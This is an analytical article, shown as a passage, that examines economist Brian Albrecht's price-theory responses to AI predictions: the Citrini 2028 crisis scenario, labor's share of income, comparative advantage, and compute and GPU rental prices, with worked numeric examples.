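# Brian Albrecht's price-theory analysis of artificial intelligence

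## What price theory is and how Economic Forces applies it to AI

Brian Albrecht is an economist who examines public arguments about artificial intelligence using price theory, the study of how prices and people's responses to them adjust across connected markets. In the first half of 2026 he responded to three predictions: that AI will bring down the economy, that it will push the share of income paid to workers to zero, and that it will do to workers what tractors did to horses. His reply to each is roughly that the forecaster stops too early, at a firm losing revenue or a worker losing a job, without asking which prices change as a result and what people then do. Albrecht intentionally uses reasoning that rarely requires more than a first-year economics course.

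### The authors and ICLE

Albrecht earned a doctorate at the University of Minnesota in 2020. He is chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank in Portland, Oregon, whose staff write mostly about competition law and regulation. His co-author, Josh Hendrickson, teaches at the University of Mississippi and works on monetary economics, political economy and economic history. In their weekly newsletter, *Economic Forces*, they set out to work through price theory, an approach that places like UCLA and Chicago used to teach. Five years after it started, the newsletter had 23,000 subscribers by its own count, and Albrecht was writing a book on price theory for Stripe Press.

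Albrecht's policy views lean against government intervention in markets, which matters for weighing his advice on AI. He opposes price controls, including rent control, and doubts many of the US government's antitrust cases against large technology companies. In a 2026 interview, Human Progress asked him about capping gasoline prices during the conflict in Iran. He answered that a cap hides the missing supply without replacing it, as in the 1970s, when the scarcity showed up as lines at gas stations. He thinks most mergers resemble the growth of Walmart in producing real savings and lower prices, though he would judge airline mergers case by case. He does see a possible role for policy if shoppers start spending effort to hide their identity from sellers who personalize prices, because that effort is waste.

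### Prices, alternatives and connected markets

Economist Glen Weyl's *Price Theory* (2019) defines the tradition as analysis that reduces a rich, often incompletely specified model to a few "prices" that are roughly enough to solve a simple allocation problem. These include wages (the price of an hour's work) and interest (the price of waiting), as well as shop prices. Weyl traces the tradition from the early nineteenth century until it became confined to the Chicago School, the circle of economists around Milton Friedman, George Stigler and Gary Becker. At UCLA, Armen Alchian and William Allen wrote the textbook that became *Universal Economics*, which Econlib ranks first among resources for old-style price theory.

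In the podcast episode *What is Price Theory?*, Albrecht and Hendrickson name their themes: exchange, competition everywhere, opportunity costs, the value of simple models, and the idea that markets clear "somehow". The last theme means that when a price does not match buyers to sellers, something else will. Albrecht gives an example in *AI's impact on the labor market (with Brian Albrecht)*, a conversation with Eric Seufert. Taylor Swift charges less for tickets than fans would pay, so fans compete by logging on at the right moment.

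Albrecht uses Friedrich Hayek's example of tin to show how prices transmit information between markets. The managers of a factory that uses tin don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal. They see the price rise and use less tin.

Suppose food packers buy tin cans at price $p$ and glass jars at price $q$, both in cents, and count containers in thousands a day:

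- Cans: packers want $120 - 2p + q$, and makers supply $2p$.
- Jars: packers want $120 - 2q + p$, and makers supply $2q$.

Each demand curve slopes down because packers buy fewer cans when cans get more expensive. Packers also buy more cans when *jars* get more expensive, so the two goods are substitutes. Cans and can openers are complements, because people buy more openers when cans get cheaper. The supply curves slope up because of opportunity cost, the value of a resource in its best alternative use. A furnace can't make jars and bottles at the same time, so to get more jars the packers have to outbid people who want bottles. At 40 cents each, both markets clear, with 80 cans and 80 jars sold.

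Now a mine closes, and can makers supply 30 fewer cans at every price. At 40 cents, packers still want 80 cans but find only 50, so they bid the price up. If jars stayed at 40 cents, cans would settle at 47.5 cents, with 65 sold. But at that can price, packers want 87.5 jars and glassmakers supply only 80, so the price of jars rises too, and some packers switch back to cans. These adjustments get smaller and stop when cans cost 48 cents and jars 42. Packers then buy 66 cans and 84 jars.

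The loss is 10 containers out of 160, whereas someone who looked only at the mine would have forecast 30. Packers shift toward glass because a can, which used to cost the same as a jar, now costs about 14% more. A legal cap of 40 cents on cans would leave the whole shortage of 30 in place, which is Albrecht's complaint about price caps on gasoline.

The example also has a gap that recurs in the AI debate. The equations give the prices at which the two markets settle, but not how long settling takes, which could be a month or ten years. They also leave out the miners.

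The same terms apply to labor and other inputs. An input is a substitute for labor if making it cheaper lowers demand for labor, and a complement if it raises that demand. Translation software might be a substitute for translators and a complement to the editors who check its output. Albrecht thinks opportunity cost would remain even with very capable machines. He told Human Progress that if AI did all the work, time with his children would still be scarce, and that any kind of scarcity creates tradeoffs.

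### "Price theory. RIP?"

Many economists have moved away from price theory. The Cato Institute, which wants it revived, says the profession has drifted toward either highly theoretical microeconomics or data work with little theory. The economist Tyler Cowen goes further in his 2026 book, *The Marginal Revolution: Rise and Decline, and the Pending AI Revolution*, and calls price theory a niche interest within economics. Albrecht (2026) responds to Cowen in an April 9 post, *Price theory. RIP?*

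Albrecht grants most of Cowen's facts. Theoretical papers of all kinds saw their share of the top journals fall by 30 percentage points between 1963 and 2011. Graduate programs recruit mathematics and computer science majors on the assumption that they can learn the economics later. Steve Levitt, who retired from Chicago at 57, says the Chicago version of price theory has lost. Cowen's most striking example is a machine-learning model that predicts stock returns with 360,000 factors and has pricing errors 54.8% lower than those of the classic six-factor model. Cowen asks what human intuition could rest on so many factors.

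Albrecht replies that Cowen has judged price theory as a research technique, when its main job lies "upstream" of technique. Somebody has to decide whether a question makes sense, whether the proposed mechanism is plausible and whether the result will hold elsewhere. Albrecht cites the 360,000-factor model as an example, since nobody can tell from the model itself whether its factors reflect economic mechanisms or noise. He also notes that Cowen uses price theory to explain its own decline, arguing that economists started competing on something else once it became hard to understand marginal reasoning better than their rivals.

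Albrecht's main example of this reasoning is "greedflation", the claim that corporate greed caused the inflation after Covid. He follows Hendrickson, who asked in an earlier newsletter, "Price Theory as an Antidote", why firms everywhere would suddenly raise their markups at once. Albrecht argues that in the standard model, a firm can pass on only part of a cost increase, so its markup shrinks. If markups grew, demand must have risen.

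This argument is less secure than he makes it sound, because it depends on the shape of the demand curve. Suppose a single seller can sell $100 - P$ units at price $P$. With a unit cost of 20 the most profitable price is 60, and with a cost of 40 it is 70, so the margin drops from 40 to 30, as Albrecht expects. But if each 1% rise in price always cuts sales by about 3%, the most profitable price is one and a half times cost. The price then rises from 30 to 60, and the margin doubles from 10 to 20 with no change in demand. Albrecht himself quotes the economist Christopher Conlon, who says that prices rising by more than costs is a generic feature of markets with market power. Wider margins are therefore not enough, without further evidence, to show either greed or rising demand.

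On AI, the post draws on the economist Lynne Kiesling, who replied to Cowen in Knowledge Problem's *AI, Price Theory, and the Future of Economics Research*. Kiesling treats AI as a shock to relative prices inside universities. Literature searches, coding and data cleaning become cheap, so judgment about what is worth studying becomes relatively scarce and more valuable. In the terms above, judgment is a complement to AI. It may not remain one, however. Kiesling herself cites work by Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan suggesting that algorithms can also take over parts of theory-building, including judgments about which theory matters in a given setting. If they do this well and cheaply, AI becomes a substitute for judgment, and the same reasoning implies that judgment becomes less valuable.

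Albrecht ends by claiming that demand for economic reasoning has grown, but he offers no measure of that demand. He concedes that the reasoning itself has also declined, though less than the journals suggest.

### The posts on AI

The body of work is small. Albrecht's case rests mainly on four newsletter posts from 2026, all of them his and none by Hendrickson:

- January 8, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*: labor's share of income reaches zero only under extreme assumptions about capital.
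- February 26, *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*: a reply to a scenario from Citrini Research, in which AI causes an economic crisis by 2028.
- May 7, *You are not a horse*: human labor becomes obsolete only if every dollar that AI saves goes to things with no human work in them.
- June 4, *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*: the case against taxing computing power.

A working paper gives the mathematics behind the May post. Albrecht has also discussed AI in op-eds about competition policy. RealClearMarkets' *Brian Albrecht* page lists one from February 2025 that presents the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence against an AI monopoly, and one from November 2025 on what the failed antitrust case against Meta implies for AI. Hendrickson contributes to the AI argument indirectly, through the phrase about price theory as an antidote, which Albrecht applies to the Citrini scenario.

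ICLE ran an edited version of the newsletter's May post on its blog, Truth on the Market, under the title *Why Humans Are (Probably) Not Headed for the Glue Factory*. Others at ICLE write about AI separately from Albrecht. Eric Fruits and Kristian Stout, for example, wrote an overview of the early research on AI and productivity, which ICLE describes on its page *Eric Fruits Quoted in Conversable Economist on AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*.

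Four blog posts have reached a fairly wide audience, especially in arguments about tax. A DealBook article in the *New York Times* cited Albrecht as a counterpoint to proposals for taxing capital, according to ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Cited in The New York Times on AI Tax Proposals*. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger whose proposal the June post disputes, raised a useful objection to the standards used in that post. Albrecht had addressed it to readers who care about output, total surplus and deadweight loss (the value of the trades that a tax prevents). The blogger agreed that a compute tax does badly by those standards, but had been asking what a government should do if ordinary taxes already raise nearly all they can and a debt spiral still threatens.

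### How Albrecht argues

In the February post, Albrecht describes the whole toolkit as supply and demand, accounting identities, and the question "And then what?" Accounting identities are true by definition. For example, every dollar somebody spends is a dollar somebody else receives. He told Seufert that much writing on AI is either too focused on technical detail or "too clever by half", and that public debate benefits from models with one or two moving parts.

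Albrecht begins with a standard economic model that predates worries about AI and asks what would have to be true for it to produce the alarming conclusion. He does this most clearly in the January post, where he takes an ordinary growth model, with demand and supply curves for capital, and looks for the conditions under which workers' share of income falls all the way to zero. He then follows the adjustment past its first step. A household that pays an AI less than it used to pay an accountant has money left over, and the May post is largely about where that money goes.

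This method is good at finding a missing assumption, but it cannot show that the assumption is false. Albrecht accepts as obvious that if AI were a perfect substitute for human labor, any cost advantage would shift all the work to AI. He disputes how close AI is to being a perfect substitute. Standard models don't settle that question because they take the degree of substitution as given, so the evidence for it has to come from outside the models.

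Albrecht accepts that panics and downward spirals happen, but he treats the dampening effect of prices as the default. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts a spiral to give a specific reason why prices would fail to stop it. Readers who think AI differs in kind from earlier technologies will be less willing to accept that default. The tin example leaves out timing, but on that point Albrecht concedes that earlier transitions were painful for people and that this one will be too. In January, he said he had "no idea" what would happen to incomes if AI could do everything that people can.

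## Price adjustment and comparative advantage against the prediction of an AI crisis

### The scenario for 2028

Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) is written as an investment memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% since October 2026. Citrini wrote it with Alap Shah, who had the idea, and they call it a scenario rather than a prediction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, reports that Citrini's founder, James Van Geelen, had warned of trouble for white-collar workers since at least April 2025.

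In the story, coding agents become good enough in late 2025 for companies to build in weeks the software they used to rent. During 2026, software vendors cut their prices, lay people off and spend part of the savings on AI. ServiceNow, which charges per user, loses 15% of its licenses at clients that cut 15% of their staff. Shopping agents then threaten the profits of middlemen such as travel sites, insurers, delivery apps and card networks, which depended on customers not bothering to compare prices. A product manager on $180,000 a year loses her job and ends up driving for Uber for $45,000.

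People like her do much of the country's spending. As they cut back, the firms that sell to them buy more AI to protect their margins, and the layoffs continue in "a negative feedback loop with no natural brake". A recession begins by the second quarter of 2027. Software companies default on their loans, and by mid-2028 investors are wondering about the $13 trillion mortgage market. Labor's share of GDP has dropped from 56% in 2024 to 46%. Citrini Research calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

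Albrecht accepts much of this as a description of individual companies. He finds the account of ServiceNow well observed and thinks DoorDash might lose its hold on customers. But he objects to generalizing from those companies to the whole economy, a step he thinks a few basic principles rule out from the start.

### Output is always somebody's income

Since every dollar spent is a dollar received, GDP is the same whether statisticians add up output or income. Albrecht argues that if a cluster of chips in North Dakota does the work of 10,000 office workers, its owner collects the revenue. When labor's share of income falls by ten points, capital's share rises by the same amount. The owners consume part of that income and save the rest, and their savings finance investment. "Ghost GDP", as Citrini Research defines it, therefore can't exist.

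That is right, but it doesn't follow that spending will hold up. The identity also holds in every recession, when output and income are both low. Citrini Research describes real GDP shrinking for two quarters in a row by mid-2027, which is consistent with the identity. The essay is muddled on this point, since a later passage says the output is "still there". Albrecht is right that GDP can't rise while every component of spending falls, but the predicted recession doesn't depend on the phrase "Ghost GDP".

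A toy economy shows how. Suppose output is 100, with no government and no foreign trade. Workers earn 56 and spend all of it. Owners earn 44 and spend half, so consumption is 78, and investment of 22 takes up the rest. Now AI cuts the workers' share to 46%:

- If output stayed at 100, workers would spend 46 and owners 27. Consumption would be 73, and investment would have to rise to 27 for firms to sell everything they make.
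- If investment stays at 22, firms can't sell everything, and they cut production until output is about 81.5. Workers then earn 37.5 and owners 44.

In the second case, every dollar of output is still somebody's income. The owners earn the same amount as before, which is now a larger share of a smaller economy, so the workers bear the whole loss. The example is deliberately harsh because only production adjusts, but it shows that Albrecht's argument lacks a reason for investment, or some other spending, to rise by 5.

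Other economists have examined whether an AI boom could crash the economy. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, published on Noahpinion, the blogger Noah Smith complains that Citrini Research gives no explicit model. He sees two vaguely plausible ways for an AI productivity boom to cause a crash, neither very likely. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas asks who will buy the extra output if the wage share collapses, starting with a hypothetical island where 100 workers and 10 owners all eat fish and coconuts. The notes to an interview with Imas on Empiricrafting list the ingredients of a collapse in demand: people who spend different fractions of any extra income, people who already have all they want, and interest rates stuck at zero.

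Albrecht cites Smith and Imas as economists who applied standard tools to arguments like this and found that the scenario didn't hold up. They support his view that the standard tools are enough. But if the same tools can also be used to derive a slump, they don't rule one out in advance.

### Investment, imports and interest rates

Albrecht suggests that the extra spending could come from building data centers, which he calls enormous investment demand. This spending is large, but much smaller than the shift in income that Citrini Research imagines. A shift of ten points of GDP in a $28 trillion economy is $2.8 trillion a year. If owners spend half of what they receive, as in the toy economy, consumption falls by $1.4 trillion. The biggest cloud companies in the scenario spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centers, or $600–800 billion a year, and much of that isn't new. Furman (2026),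 in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts the existing US buildout, including the equipment inside the buildings, at roughly $840 billion a year.

A dollar spent on a US data center also often becomes income in another country. Furman simulated the buildout in FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that imports account for 75% of this extra spending, with a share near 90% for computers and about 10% for construction. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP for American producers. In the simulation, the buildout raises GDP by about 0.3% and lowers unemployment by 0.1 percentage point. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total effect to a gain of about 0.6% in GDP and a drop of about 0.3 points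 in unemployment.

These figures cover only demand, not any effect of AI on productivity, and Furman warns that they come from one model. For Albrecht's argument, they mean that data centers are better at absorbing the world's savings than at supporting American jobs. Citrini Research allows for some of this, since Taiwan and South Korea do well in its scenario.

AI has so far added to US demand, the opposite of what Citrini Research fears. Furman describes an economy already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above target. Interest rates rise in response and hold back housing and other activity that depends on borrowing. Private investment outside data centers and their equipment has slipped from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), also reports rising prices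 for data center inputs such as memory chips, and only small effects of AI on jobs and productivity so far. None of this tests what would happen after mass layoffs, because there haven't been any on the scale Citrini Research describes.

If demand did fall short, the obvious response would be to cut interest rates. Citrini Research thinks that wouldn't work, because an AI agent would still do a $180,000 product manager's job for $200 a month. Rate cuts wouldn't bring that job back, but the Fed only has to get somebody to spend. In the toy economy, cheaper borrowing that lifted investment from 22 to 27 would keep output at 100, although workers would still earn 46 instead of 56.

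It is less certain whether the Fed could manage it. Luca Fornaro and a co-author model an economy in which AI may cause a slump by taking income from workers, who spend most of what they earn. Expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. But AI also worsens the central bank's short-run trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and weak demand may later require interest rates below zero, when the bank can't cut that far. The economists suggest supplementing monetary policy with employment subsidies and lower taxes on labor.

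The market maker Citadel Securities was more dismissive in its reply to Citrini Research, written by Frank Flight and covered by Fortune (2026). In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026), Citadel lists what a lasting fall in demand would take: faster adoption, near-total replacement of labor, no response from government budgets, almost no absorption by investment, and unlimited growth in computing power. That list looks too demanding, because in the toy economy a ten-point drop in labor's share is enough if investment fails to respond, even with most people still working. The conditions about budgets and investment are the important ones, and Citrini Research in effect assumes both, with politicians still bickering over transfers in June 2028.

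### Prices as a brake

Albrecht argues that prices are the brake on the loop said to have "no natural brake." When AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it or have money left for something else. The revenue a firm loses when its price falls is money its customers save. In an example from Citrini Research, a procurement manager gets 30% off a software renewal. On a $500,000 contract, the vendor would lose $150,000 and the customer would save the same amount.

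The essay also describes a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its employees lose $30 million, half of which goes to AI suppliers. The remaining $15 million goes to the company's owners or, if its rivals are cutting prices too, to its customers. Citrini Research mostly follows the $30 million that employees lose, and Albrecht complains that nobody asks what happens to the rest.

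Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) contains a stronger version of this argument, based on Say's law, the old claim that producing goods generates the income to buy them. If AI produces a huge quantity of goods and earns its owners billions, prices must adjust until most people can afford a lot of those goods, even if many dislike how the income is distributed.

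Price adjustment works best when one price falls relative to others. If wages and prices fall together, debts stay the same. Suppose the product manager owes $40,000 a year on her mortgage. At her old salary she had $140,000 left after paying it, before tax, and as a driver she has $5,000. If shop prices fall 10%, she saves $500.

Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, also sees debt as the only way AI could cause a recession. The people and firms that lose from AI would have to be so indebted that they cut their spending by much more than the winners raise theirs. Krugman sees no evidence of that, and can't think of a case where technological disruption by itself caused a crisis. Streaming wiped out video rental stores without causing a crisis, and the tech boom of the 1990s caused a recession only when it ended.

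Albrecht expects anyone who predicts a spiral to explain why prices won't stop it, and says that Citrini Research never does. This is too strong, because the second half of Citrini Research's essay is a story about debt, in which loans to software companies and mortgages to well-paid professionals both assumed incomes that the borrowers then lose to AI. Albrecht mentions the defaults in his summary but doesn't come back to them. He could reasonably have called the story unlikely. Even in the essay's scenario for June 2028, mortgage delinquencies are well below their 2008 levels.

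Albrecht's argument about scale is stronger. The US has about 160 million workers and 6 million firms, and a hospital can't replace its nurses at a mid-year budget review. Unemployment of 10.2% would mean roughly 16 million people out of work, far more than layoffs at software companies could account for. The product manager who now drives for Uber wouldn't count as unemployed.

Citrini Research offers a partial answer by counting spending instead of jobs. By its figures, the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2% fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3–4%. A nurse may be safe from AI while a waiter who served product managers loses work because they spend less. If markets are as connected as price theory implies, lost income spreads through them as well as lower prices.

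### Comparative advantage and the wage that goes with it

Citrini Research writes that AI makes dozens of roles obsolete for every new one it creates. Albrecht points out that this claim tacitly assumes people lose any task AI does better. Comparative advantage is what matters, and he argues that humans must have one in something.

In Albrecht's example, AI is 100 times better than a human at coding and 10 times better at in-person care. If a human hour produces one unit of either, an AI hour produces 100 units of coding or 10 units of care. AI therefore gives up 10 units of coding for each unit of care, while a human gives up only 1. With one AI hour and ten human hours, they produce 10 units of care and 10 of coding if AI does the care and the humans code. If they swap, they produce the same 10 units of care and 100 of coding.

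The example depends on AI having a larger lead in one task than in the other. If AI were a hundred times as productive as humans in both tasks, neither side would have a comparative advantage, though the humans could still add to output. The example also leaves out wages, which is a larger problem. Albrecht concedes that wages may fall in some tasks, and calls this the adjustment that makes humans competitive, but he doesn't say how far they might fall.

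Suppose anyone can rent unlimited AI hours at *c* each. An AI hour yields 10 units of care, so a unit costs *c*/10, and nobody will pay a human more than that for an hour of care. That ceiling is $20 when *c* is $200 and $1 when *c* is $10. At $1, the human still has a comparative advantage in care, since coding would pay 10 cents. Econlib cites a 2025 model by the economist Restrepo in which wages likewise converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills.

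The unlimited supply causes the damage. In Albrecht's example, an AI that does care work has to stop coding. But if customers can always rent another hour of AI time for $10, the coding still gets done.

One reply is therefore that computing power will stay scarce. Econlib argues that it requires land, capital and electricity, and that cheaper computing creates new uses, so demand may grow faster than supply. People with valuable uses would then keep bidding *c* up, which is why the rental prices of AI chips matter to this argument. Econlib also estimates that transistor density can improve only 140-fold before transistors reach the width of an atom. Even then, if costs fell in proportion, *c* would go from $200 to $1.43, and the ceiling on an hour of care would be 14 cents. Better software could lower that ceiling further. The cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI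 model, fell 280-fold in about two years.

The other reply is that AI makes goods cheaper, so a low wage buys more than it seems to. The table uses the same two values of *c* and adds a $40 electricity bill that doesn't depend on *c*.

| Cost of an AI hour | Ceiling on an hour of human care | Price of a unit of coding | Coding that an hour's wage buys | Hours of work to pay the bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
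| $200 | $20 | $2 | 10 units | 2 |
| $10 | $1 | $0.10 | 10 units | 40 |

Without AI, an hour of care would trade for one unit of coding, so the care worker gains a lot when AI arrives. But the further fall in *c* doesn't add to that gain, because the wage and the price of coding drop together. The lower wage leaves the worker less able to afford anything that doesn't get cheaper along with AI, such as land, power or payments on an existing mortgage. The reply works better if AI improves at coding while its cost per hour and its skill at care stay the same. The wage then stays at $20 and buys more code. So the result depends on which tasks AI gets better at, which comparative advantage alone doesn't determine.

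### Whether AI requires new economics

Albrecht ends by rejecting the idea that AI requires "a whole new economics". Some people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) believe instead that an economics education makes it harder to think about AI. By AGI they mean chips, software and robots that can do what ambitious adults do, including research and running companies.

Part of their case is about the words "labor" and "capital". Economists tend to class AI as capital, like factory machines, but AGI would find its own work and learn new skills as people do. Factories could also mass-produce it. Albrecht's trading example treats AI as a partner with limited hours, and AGI that builds more AGI would gradually remove that limit. Existing economics can already be used to analyze the case of unlimited hours at cost *c*, but the outlook for wages is much gloomier than in his post.

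The critics also doubt that a market for AGI could ever settle. They argue that more workers find more things to do and that more production makes a product cheaper to build, so AGI would keep creating demand for itself while its cost fell. This departs less from textbook economics than it seems to, because a market can clear every day while its price and quantity change quickly. Shortages of chips and electricity would also slow the process. Albrecht grants that growth can cause more growth and that supply curves can slope downward.

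The warning about GDP is fair, and it applies to how people use estimates like Furman's. A cheap technology can change people's lives a great deal while adding little to measured output, so the 0.3% figure is some evidence about demand in 2026 but very little evidence about how important AI is.

Supply and demand describe what people do when they have to trade for what they want, so price theory can't answer the objection that a party much stronger than everyone else may do better by taking what it wants by force. Critics who expect AGI to outnumber and outthink humans consider that a real danger. Albrecht doesn't address it. He limits his claim about comparative advantage to the present, plus a bet that there will still be human labor in 2028. That limit is reasonable for a dispute about layoffs and mortgages over two years. Price theory is enough for that dispute, but it would be a poor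 guide to a world in which people could no longer count on keeping what they own.

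## Supply and demand for compute and other AI capital

If customers can always rent another hour of AI, income that used to go to workers goes to the owners of the machines instead. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predict that capital's share of income will rise to 1 once machines can replace labor throughout the economy. They conclude that a global, highly progressive tax on capital will then be "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from growing extreme. Albrecht replied ten days later, on January 8, 2026. He accepts that capital's share may rise a long way, but he calls a labor share of zero a knife-edge case and thinks the tax would hurt workers.

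Both sides start from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 book, which argued that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough hands to use them, so accumulating capital has lowered its return and raised wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates that found capital does not easily replace labor in the US. Albrecht agrees about the history but disagrees with them about what happens when capital no longer needs workers.

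### Two routes to a zero labor share

Albrecht holds the number of workers fixed and draws a market for capital. Demand slopes down because each extra machine adds less value than the one before. On the supply side, savers fund machines only if the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year. These two add up to the hurdle rate, and capital stops accumulating when its return falls to that rate.

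In this framework, Albrecht finds two ways labor's share of income could fall to zero. Capital and labor could be perfect substitutes, so that humans have no comparative advantage in anything, or capital could grow without limit, so that its income dwarfs wages even if wages are rising.

The first route is less distinct from the second than he suggests. Suppose each machine adds 0.4 to output and each worker adds 0.6, whatever the mix. A worker still adds 0.6 when there are a million machines, so labor's share approaches zero only if the number of machines keeps growing, which is the second route.

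Critics have mostly attacked perfect substitution, according to a New Yorker passage reproduced in ICLE's *Brian Albrecht Quoted in The New Yorker*. The passage quotes Albrecht's view that "standard economic principles apply" during what will probably be a long transition. But an elasticity of substitution above one is enough for Trammell and Patel's argument, provided capital keeps accumulating.

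### When accumulation never stops

Take a constant-elasticity production function with productivity 1, an elasticity of 2 and a weight of 0.4 on capital:

$$Y = \left(0.4\sqrt{K} + 0.6\sqrt{L}\right)^2$$

With $k$ units of capital per worker, one more unit of capital adds $0.16 + 0.24/\sqrt{k}$ to output. The second term shrinks toward zero as $k$ grows, so the return falls toward 0.4², or 16%, but never below it. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor were below one, the return would fall to zero and accumulation would always stop at some point.

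Albrecht describes three scenarios:

- **Historical:** substitution is hard, the curves cross, and capital's share stays around 30–40%.
- **Transition:** substitution is easy, but the curves still cross. Capital's share might reach 70%.
- **Endpoint:** the return stays above the hurdle forever, and labor's share falls toward zero.

Albrecht objects that Trammell and Patel jump from easy substitution to the endpoint without considering the transition. The example supports his logic. With a hurdle rate of 8%, capital grows forever because its return never falls below 16%. Albrecht's own hurdle rate for AI hardware is 33% (30% depreciation plus 3% impatience). At that rate, accumulation stops when capital's share reaches 48%. At a 20% rate, it stops at 80%.

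Workers are better off in the second case. Their share of income is 20% instead of 52%, but the wage is 1.8 instead of 0.7 because each works with far more capital. The day after Albrecht's post, Trammell and Patel added a note that doesn't mention him. In it, they also accept that wages "may even be very high" under full automation. They worry about relative incomes instead.

The 16% limiting return depends entirely on the numbers in the example. Raising capital's weight from 0.4 to about 0.58 would lift it above 33%, and so would slightly more than doubling productivity. Automation could plausibly do either. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in an automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, so they wouldn't consider a 33% hurdle high.

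Albrecht's other obstacle is a possible shortage of something else, such as land. That would stop the accumulation but wouldn't necessarily help workers. If land were the bottleneck and labor were not, the income would go to landowners. Trammell and Patel put the share of income from natural resources at about 5% today and expect it to approach 100% only in a distant future with many solar panels and robot factories.

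### What "robots building robots" means

Albrecht finds four possible meanings in the phrase "robots building robots", which people often use to defend endless accumulation. Machines might need fewer workers to run and maintain them, or they might mine their own materials and generate their own power, so that other shortages matter less. With either change, the return on capital would fall more slowly as capital accumulates, which flattens the demand curve. The phrase could also mean that machines become cheaper to build and install, or that owners can move them wherever returns are highest. Those changes lower or flatten the supply curve.

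All four lead to more capital and make it more likely that the curves never cross. Whether they cross depends on the size of the effects, which neither the essay nor the reply estimates.

### The rental price of a chip

Albrecht objects that the fast progress that lets AI replace workers also works against that replacement, because it makes last year's AI obsolete and investors have to recover the loss through the rental price. He breaks a machine's rental price into interest on the money tied up in it, physical wear, and the fall in its resale value.

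Suppose a chip costs 100 now, an equivalent one will cost 75 next year, and interest and wear are each 5% a year. To break even over the year, the owner must earn 5 to cover interest, 3.75 for wear (5% of next year's price) and 25 for lost resale value, or about 34 in all. If the price didn't fall, the owner would need only 10, so obsolescence more than triples the earnings required.

But next year's buyer pays 75. If the price keeps falling by a quarter each year, the rental needed is about 25 next year and 19 the year after. A chip that does work worth 20 a year is therefore a bad investment today but a good one in two years, so obsolescence only delays the purchase.

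The same thing happens in the growth example. After three years of such price falls, a dollar of saving buys 2.37 times as much capital, which raises the limiting return per dollar from 16% to 38% and clears the 34% hurdle. If progress stops instead, so does obsolescence, and the hurdle drops to 10%, which 16% clears easily. Albrecht's growth model assumes that a dollar always buys the same amount of capital. He adds the loss on old machines to the hurdle but leaves out the cheaper new machines that cause it. (He does discuss cheaper capital under "robots building robots", but there his formula only removes installation costs, a gain with a ceiling.)

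The argument would work if the machines physically wore out at 30% a year, since wear doesn't make their replacements any cheaper.

### What happened to chip prices in 2026

Thirty percent was a reasonable guess for the depreciation rate. Trammell and Patel cite the same rate, from a 2020 study, for GPUs, the chips that run most AI. An old rule of thumb for capital in general is 5–10%. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* recounts the investor Michael Burry's argument that AI chips would be obsolete in two or three years. Amazon cut its estimate of the useful life of some of its AI hardware from six years to five.

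For much of 2026, old chips became more expensive to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* tracks one-year contracts for Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022. The price rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and some customers renewed at the rates they had signed two or three years before. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives a cloud price of $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn in early September, up 22% in a month. This is a different kind of price from the one-year contract rate, and it moved between the mid-$2 range and just above $3 within 30 days. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, the cloud company CoreWeave has signed contracts running into 2029 for chips from 2020.

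One reason was that demand surged as companies began running AI agents at scale. Another was that memory got so expensive that server makers raised their prices, and some operators then delayed new data centers, according to SemiAnalysis. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* adds that older chips suit open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The cheapest suitable open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of what a comparable closed model costs. SemiAnalysis helps to arrange rentals and Ornn runs a market in them, so both have a commercial interest in the subject.

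Patel's more general explanation, in a 2026 blog post, is that smarter models earn more from the same chip. An H100 that could do the work of a human software engineer should rent for over $250,000 a year, about 15 times the spot price at the time. The leading labs' computing capacity grows only about threefold a year, and factories can't speed up much. Patel expects compute to become cheap again eventually, once robots can turn sand and copper into computers.

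These figures show that a chip can keep its earning power for years while better ones arrive, but they don't measure depreciation directly, because resale values depend on what buyers expect later rentals to be. If the owner in the example charged 34 and the price then stayed at 100, the return after wear would be 29% instead of 5%. The margin looks much thinner for the industry as a whole. Blockworks reports Azeem Azhar's estimates that AI compute outside China brought in $25 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, against $21 billion of depreciation, which leaves $4 billion to cover every other cost, including interest.

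The most recent evidence favors Albrecht. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the late fall. The earlier shortage may have hidden obsolescence for a while.

### Data and barriers to entry

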